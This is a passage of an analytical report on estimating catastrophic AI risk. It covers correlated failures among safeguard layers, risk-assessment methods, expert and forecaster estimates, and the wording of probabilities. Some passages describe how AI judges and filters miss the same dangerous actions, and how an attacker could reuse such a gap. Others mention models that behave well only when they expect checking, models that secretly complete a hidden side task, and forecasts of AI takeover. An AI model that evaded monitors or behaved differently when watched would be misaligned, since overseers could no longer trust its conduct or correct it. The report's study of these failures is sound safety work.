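| One mistaken assumption | Staff assume that the assistant's written reasoning reveals its plans | Testing, monitoring and response |
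| An attacker who adapts | Someone rewrites a request until nothing stops it | Potentially every layer |

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often some safeguards for AI agents fail together. The test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as exposing passwords or destroying data. Several AI models judged each action, and a separate program checked it against 174 fixed rules for detecting dangerous patterns in the text.

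Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 actions). When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The simple model matches this result only if β is between 40% and 50%, so the 5% in the three-layer example looks optimistic.

The fixed rules worked much better as a second layer. They missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The data were too limited for Yang to establish independence. A safeguard that fails independently of the others can still add little protection. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one set, which covered areas they were not written for, such as cloud computing.

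Using judges from different companies did not help much. One possible reason is that some dangerous actions are hard for any language model to recognise, so two judges can miss the same ones without sharing a particular defect. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap in their errors this explained.

Software engineers found a similar problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also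 found substantial joint failure.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, replacing a monitor with a more capable one could lower the monitor's error rate but raise β, so the joint failure rate might fall much less than the developer expects.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A broken filter is often more like the spare, because everything seems normal until a harmful request arrives. A filter that breaks once a year is off for about 0.3% of the time if staff repair it within a day. If they take eleven months to notice, as happened with one of Anthropic's classifiers, it is off for 92% of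 the year, and the other safeguards have far longer to fail while it is down.

Any calculation that assumes safeguards fail at random is too optimistic when someone is attacking them. In Yang's test, the fixed rules and one judge both missed 7 of the 560 actions, or 1.3%. An attacker who discovered one of those seven could use it repeatedly, and the two layers would then fail nearly every time. Yang's test did not include attackers who adapt.

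*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests reducing shared failures by using barriers that depend on different measurements, technologies or power sources. For the engineering assistant, a developer could combine a monitor that reads text with a mechanical limit on tank pressure that no software can override. Any persuasive wording that got past the monitor would not affect the limit.

### Applying risk assessment to AI

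*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of PRA for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, knowledge, access and tools, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one feature at a time and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the rest stayed the same. They look for harm both from things the system does well and from its mistakes, so the method covers the honest errors that Anthropic's misalignment assessment excludes.

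The assessors then trace the steps from each hazard to its effects on society and rate likelihood and severity on standard scales. A workbook combines the ratings into a report card of risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as powers of ten, because there is too little data for precise probabilities. For example, an assessor might put the annual chance of a poison gas release between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the death toll between 100 and 1,000. The expected toll for this one scenario would then span a hundredfold range, from 0.1 to 10 deaths a year.

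SaferAI's approach produces estimates in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each kind, they calculated

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team divided the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving between computers. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. They first estimated every factor without AI, using crime data and expert review, and then estimated how AI would change it.

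No one has measured how much a particular AI model helps with each step, so the team asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with help from a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Their estimates took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model simulated the experts. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

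In seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave higher expected damage with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, expected damage fell. Part of this fall seems to come from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI used, which lowered the averages.

The estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware attacks on small firms, human experts estimated a much greater increase in damage than simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. A minority of very high values raised the average increase in the human estimates above the range containing the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are also out of date as a guide to the best AI, since they predate the Astra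 models.

The nine models leave out the developer's safeguards and assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because determined attackers could get around the safeguards that existed at the time. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance of attackers getting that access. Estimating that chance would require an event tree like the engineering assistant's, and the safeguards in that tree could also fail together.

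The method may also miss rare, enormous losses, because experts estimate average damage and their uncertainty about it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about such losses directly in a pilot survey. When they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

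### Whether the method works without failure data

Reactor engineers can use records of how often components fail. MIRI's author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their equipment, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers. A model can also fail in ways that are not on the assessor's diagram.

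The lack of data is especially serious for joint failures, because developers have no long public record of how often refusals, filters and monitoring have failed for the same reason. The NRC has decades of operating experience to draw on, and it still raises its estimate of the probability of common-cause failure after finding a fault in one component that could affect the others.

One reader of SaferAI's account thinks experts would give better estimates if SaferAI asked them about total damage, as surveys of overall AI risk do. The reader argues that if an attack became very profitable, the number of attempts could soar. SaferAI acknowledges that it treats such factors as independent when it combines them. If AI doubled the chance of success and the extra profit then tripled the number of attempts, damage would rise sixfold, but an assessor who overlooked the connection would predict only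 a doubling.

SaferAI replies that imperfect numbers can still be useful. Critics of WASH-1400 could dispute its data and assumptions because the study had set them out, and it identified minor faults that were important even though its probabilities were contested. SaferAI's model suggests that attackers without AI have more trouble gaining administrator rights than moving between computers, while attackers using AI from late 2025 have more trouble moving between computers. A defender could investigate this change without trusting the model's estimate of total damage, but SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

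This reply is convincing about finding weak points but much less convincing about estimating the final probability. Drawing the fault tree for the engineering assistant would show that the filter and monitoring use the same list of trusted customers. The developer could separate them and reduce the risk without knowing β. But it would need strong evidence that β was close to zero to claim a joint failure rate of one in a million.

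Without such evidence, the developer should report a range. If β could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the three layers would fail together between once in 10,000 attempts and once in 200. Testing the layers together on the same harmful requests, as Yang did, would narrow this range far more than additional tests of each layer alone.

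## Using expert judgement and allowing for a mistaken assessment

A developer that doesn't know β can at least report a range, because it knows which number is missing. But it may have made mistakes it doesn't know about, such as relying on a false assumption, mistyping a figure in a spreadsheet or leaving a cause of failure out of the fault tree. **Assessment error** is the possibility that the argument behind a risk estimate is itself wrong or incomplete. When the estimate is very low, this possibility can account for nearly all the remaining risk.

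### The risk that the argument is wrong

An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really calculating what the chance would be if the expert's argument were sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore split the full probability in two. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

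where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a developer argues that the engineering assistant has a one in a million chance of contributing to a catastrophe this year. Say there is a 1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the developer's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its calculation until the answer was one in a billion, the total would hardly change. Halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

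The earlier calculation for Anthropic's Claim 1 worked the same way, but it covered only one named assumption. This formula also covers flaws that nobody has thought of.

The correction matters much less for higher estimates. If the developer's argument had given 1% instead of one in a million, allowing for the same possible flaw would have left the total at 1%.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, a mistake is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^−40. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater.

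### Choosing the two unknown numbers

The chance of a flaw is the easier of the two to estimate, because researchers have counted mistakes in similar work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. This is a minimum for the rate of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

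An assessor can also consider separately whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built on it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For the engineering assistant, the theory might be that an AI's written reasoning reveals its plans, and the model might be the event tree. An assessor who is 95% confident in the theory, 90% confident in the tree if the theory holds, and 99% confident in the arithmetic should be about 85% confident in the whole argument, which leaves about a 15% chance of a flaw.

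Experts have made each kind of mistake. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

The risk of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this risk should be for the collider. They suggest working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If the limit for the engineering assistant is 1 in 10,000 a year and there is a 15% chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw has to be below about 1 in 1,500 a year. The developer then needs a separate reason to believe the risk is that low, such as evidence that the assistant is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if all the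 reasoning about its safeguards is wrong.

The table gives the total risk for several choices of the two numbers. The developer's argument gives one in a million every time.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
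| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The totals differ by a factor of 5,000, so the formula can't turn a guess into a precise estimate. But it shows that the developer can't justify "one in a million" without strong evidence about both numbers. The chance of a flaw can also change over time, for example after a breach.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger was greater than estimated. An influential safety analysis for an American collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument left out a selection effect, since people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion.

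A second argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge in the way a disaster would require, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that both are. As with safeguards, a shared assumption can remove most of this benefit.

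Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right would matter. In their example, the method raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value instead, the estimate would fall only to about one in ten million.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

A risk assessment can be correct about everything it includes and still leave out the catastrophe that happens. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from frontier AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, to which an assessor can't assign a probability. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst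 possible, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating process for imagining more of these events:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
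4. The agency combines all these estimates into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

Carpenter and colleagues base this on an exercise that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set for insurers. It described an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses, even though no such attack had ever happened. In the AI version, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

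They want the writers and underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is. Underwriters may find that a frightening story is very improbable once someone has spelled out every step, so the process can reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

However, adding detail to a scenario may make it feel more convincing, even though the detail makes it less likely. A bomb on a particular street corner at 11 a.m., for example, is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in some city this year. Assessors would need to treat each scenario as one example of a wider class and decide how wide that class is.

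The process also can't show how much remains unimagined. If the tenth story adds as much to the estimated risk as the first, the list is far from complete, but if it adds very little, the list may be nearly complete or the writers may have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that their process should improve on using past events alone, assuming that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it. The process is still only a proposal.

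### What 272 experts said

Another way to allow for flaws and omissions is to ask experts how likely a catastrophe is overall, without requiring them to list every route to one. The MIT and University of Queensland study did this in late 2025, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In this study, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

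The team invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part. The other participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they felt knowledgeable about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

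Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives some of the highest figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
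| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

These figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one, but if the same event counted under all 18 headings, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

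The averages may also hide disagreement. If four fifths of a panel say 2% and one fifth say 42%, the average is 10%, although nobody gave that estimate. The experts in this study disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The experts may also have had different events in mind. "Catastrophic" could mean deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democracy, which may not be equally bad. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately short, so the experts probably imagined different policies.

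People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, and acknowledge that people with a record of accurate forecasting might be better calibrated. Even so, it is informative that the same experts roughly halved several estimates when they assumed a moderate effort to reduce the risks, because it shows that their 20% estimate depends on how much people do to reduce them.

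### Individual estimates and Christiano's warning

Individual estimates vary far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". The estimates may also refer to different outcomes, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

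Paul Christiano's recent estimates cover an unusually short period. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped to develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them.

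*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that his three-year estimate applies only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would reach only 27% after three years. If both estimates assume the same inaction, Christiano must expect the risk to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years.

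In an interview, Christiano also gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, there could be an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is a forecast of what an AI could do, whereas the 10% is the chance he gives that AI will actually take over. Readers who confuse the two would overstate his estimate of a takeover by a factor of about three.

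### Specialists and forecasters

Forecasting tournaments let researchers compare subject experts with skilled forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted months and paid participants for persuading one another. It included AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter at 12% or higher and a quarter at 0.25% or lower. Few people changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

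According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournament's estimates for catastrophes by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi study's estimates were much higher, at 10% to 20%, but its threshold for a catastrophe was one million deaths, while the tournament's was around 800 million. This difference would explain some of the gap, though nobody knows how much.

### The case against using these probabilities

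The tournament figures come from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but conclude that governments should not rely on its results. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is from past cases, as an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No similar cases exist for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that the trend in deaths caused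 by AI so far would probably give a very low estimate, but that it would describe current technology, not the future systems people fear.

Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments and companies do, and no comparable theory exists for either.

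That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's record is limited evidence of how far to trust it. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and we can't tell from the record whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, which they report as 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who always reported one-in-a-million risks as 1% could therefore look like an excellent forecaster.

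They also see several reasons why estimates might be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible when it later happens, so forecasters who are unsure do better to guess high.

Their objection is partly political, as they argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers it can't justify to those people. They prefer forecasts of AI's measurable progress, along with policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend building resilience through measures such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

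That essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, before better measurements ruled out an impact. One reason it gives for optimism is that a system would have to behave reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it important ones. The evidence that models can recognise tests weakens this argument, because a model might behave well only when it predicts that people will check.

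Defenders of forecasting accept that the numbers are rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. Decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let people check who predicts AI progress accurately.

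Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that a 10% estimate has no authority merely because an expert gave it. Their argument applies equally to low estimates, because a developer that calls the risk "very low" has no past cases or reliable theory of superintelligence either. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility of underestimates because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to prove their case. But when a developer claims that its own product is safe, it seems more reasonable to expect the developer to prove it.

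They also point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. This is a fair criticism of the assessment-error formula if anyone treats the result as a measurement. It doesn't justify leaving the term out, which would amount to assuming that it is zero.

### Many low-risk worlds and a few dangerous ones

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a charitable fund's essay contest, accepts that experts' estimates are meaningful but argues that people combine them badly. It adapts a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six conditions. Two of these are that it is hard to make an AI that shares human goals, and that a misaligned AI gains enough power to take control from humanity.

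In a survey, 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, estimated how likely each step was if the previous ones had happened. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. For each of 5,000 simulated worlds, a computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together.

In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. Low risks were common because a single low answer makes the product small. If five steps each have a 90% chance and the sixth has a 2% chance, the product is 1.2%. Raising the other five to 100% would only increase it to 2%.

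The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, but this is a geometric mean, which very low values pull down sharply. If two worlds are equally likely and have risks of 0.1% and 10%, the geometric mean is about 1%. The actual chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 5%. In the simulation, 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, so the overall chance must be higher than 1.6%. The author puts the ordinary average at perhaps 15%.

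The finding that most worlds are low-risk is more interesting, but it depends on the steps being independent. The simulation draws each answer from a random person, so it assumes that a high probability for one step doesn't make a high probability for the next more likely. That seems doubtful. For example, if AI progress turns out to be very fast, both aligning a system and containing a misaligned one may be harder.

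Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 90%. The table compares the results when the steps vary separately and when one shared cause makes all six probabilities high or all six low.

| | Steps vary separately | Steps vary together |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a risk below 3% | 89% | 50% |
| Worlds with a risk above 50% | 1.6% | 50% |
| Average risk | 2.8% | 27% |

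The possible values for each step are the same in both columns, but the average risk is almost ten times higher when the steps vary together. The author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

The result also depends on the six-step structure, which assumes that only one AI gets a chance to cause the catastrophe. If 20 systems each independently had a 1.6% chance of causing it, the total would be about 28%. When the author used only the self-described experts' answers, the share of worlds with a risk below 3% fell to between 35% and 40%. So even in the original simulation, the finding that most worlds are low-risk depends on whose answers are used.

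The essay still usefully points out that an average of 15% could mean that every plausible world is moderately dangerous, or that most are fairly safe and a few are terrible. Precautions that suit a 1% risk could be badly inadequate for a 60% one, so in the second case it would be worth putting a lot of effort into finding out which kind of world we live in, for instance by testing whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

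### Why 10% and "low" can both be right

An expert who puts the risk from AI at 10% and a developer that rates its own risk as "low" are usually estimating different things, so they don't necessarily disagree. Anthropic's August 2026 rating covers harm from misalignment in two of its models as they were in July. The Delphi study's figures cover every developer, every model released by late 2030 and, for many of the risks, deliberate misuse.

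Suppose five developers each correctly estimate a 0.1% chance that their models will cause a catastrophe this year. If the risks are independent and double every year as models improve, the combined annual risk rises from 0.5% this year to 8% in the fifth year, and the risk over all five years is about 15%. A developer that calls its present risk low and an expert who puts the industry's five-year risk above 10% could therefore both be honest.

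A developer often assumes that the argument behind its risk estimate is sound, whereas an expert giving an overall opinion can allow for the possibility that it isn't. For example, if a developer argues that the risk is 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is about 0.6%.

Some disagreements are real, however. Christiano's 10% covers a single year, and five developers with a 0.1% risk each would account for only 0.5 percentage points of it. More powerful models that developers will train during the year could explain part of the difference. To find out how much disagreement remains, someone would have to ask Christiano and the developers about the same models, harm and safeguards.

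## Stating a low probability so that readers understand it

An assessor who puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% will often publish only a phrase such as "very low". Another assessor could use the same phrase for 0.01% or 2%, so readers can't tell from it whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50.

Phrases such as "very low" also can't be added, multiplied or compared with a limit. An assessor can combine the risks from five developers only if each is stated as a number. If a government decides to accept a risk of at most 1% a year, nobody can tell whether a "very low" risk is under that limit.

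### How people read "unlikely"

In 1951 Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, helped to produce an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, having assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

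In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed tying each probability phrase to a number. "Almost certainly not", for example, would mean about 7%, give or take five points. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a later exercise in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put percentages on sentences that differed only in their probability phrase. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

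The largest body of evidence on fixed scales comes from studies of climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that gives a numerical range for each of its probability phrases. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability that each one conveyed. Some readers could consult the table, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself. Readers tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table. Putting the range in the sentence helped. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

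Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with 924 people and the probability phrases that US intelligence agencies use. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time with no guidance, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to the table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, helped little. A developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to keep using their own definitions.

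Some of these errors make a risk look larger. Readers who take "very unlikely" to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended will overestimate the risk. Harris and Corner (2011) found that people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe, an effect that would be strong for a catastrophe. Wording can also influence a decision without changing the probability that readers infer. Teigen and Brun (1999) found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", though they took the two phrases to mean roughly the same probability. A reader could take "very low but not negligible" as either reassurance or a warning.

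### What the fixed scales can express

The lower ends of three official scales look like this:

| IPCC | UK intelligence yardstick | US intelligence standard |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so its authors could correctly call a 0.5% chance "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "exceptionally unlikely". The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, which stops analysts from arguing over whether a probability is 20% or 21%.

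None of the three scales is much use for catastrophes. On the IPCC scale, a developer could call a 9% annual chance of killing thousands of people "very unlikely", though few people would accept that risk. The scales also don't distinguish 0.5% from 0.0005%, although the second risk is a thousand times smaller. Medicine leaflets in the European Union use a better scale, which goes down to "very rare", meaning fewer than 1 patient in 10,000. A scale for AI risk would need similar steps, perhaps one for each power of ten.

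### Likelihood and confidence

The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about two football teams may both say "50%", but one new result should move the second person's estimate far more. The IPCC therefore rates confidence separately from likelihood, from "very low" to "very high", according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Under the US intelligence standard, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

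AI assessors often don't distinguish how probable they think a claim is from how good their evidence for it is. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. This could mean that they put the probability at about 80%, or that they thought it was much higher but had only moderately good evidence. If they meant the first, there was about a 20% chance that the model had such goals, and the low overall risk rating would have to depend almost entirely on its limited abilities and the safeguards.

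New evidence can lower both the estimated likelihood of a harm and confidence in that estimate. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. It later told METR, which was reviewing the assessment, that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says this made the reviewers slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A single rating of "very low" cannot show both changes.

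### Anthropic's "very low", from 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic used almost the same words to describe the risk from its models' own harmful actions in three successive assessments, but what those words referred to changed more than the wording. The first assessment was a pilot covering Claude Opus 4, followed by Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

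| | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Later outcome | "Catastrophic" | "Catastrophic" | "Significantly harmful" |
| Innocent mistakes | Focus on misaligned actions | Included when the stakes are high | Excluded |
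| Pathways to harm | Nine | Eight | Six |

Part of the drop to six came from Anthropic leaving out the pathways that depend on outside use, because only a limited group of customers could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic compares the second and third ratings directly, but the third assessment covers a wider range of outcomes and a narrower range of causes, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

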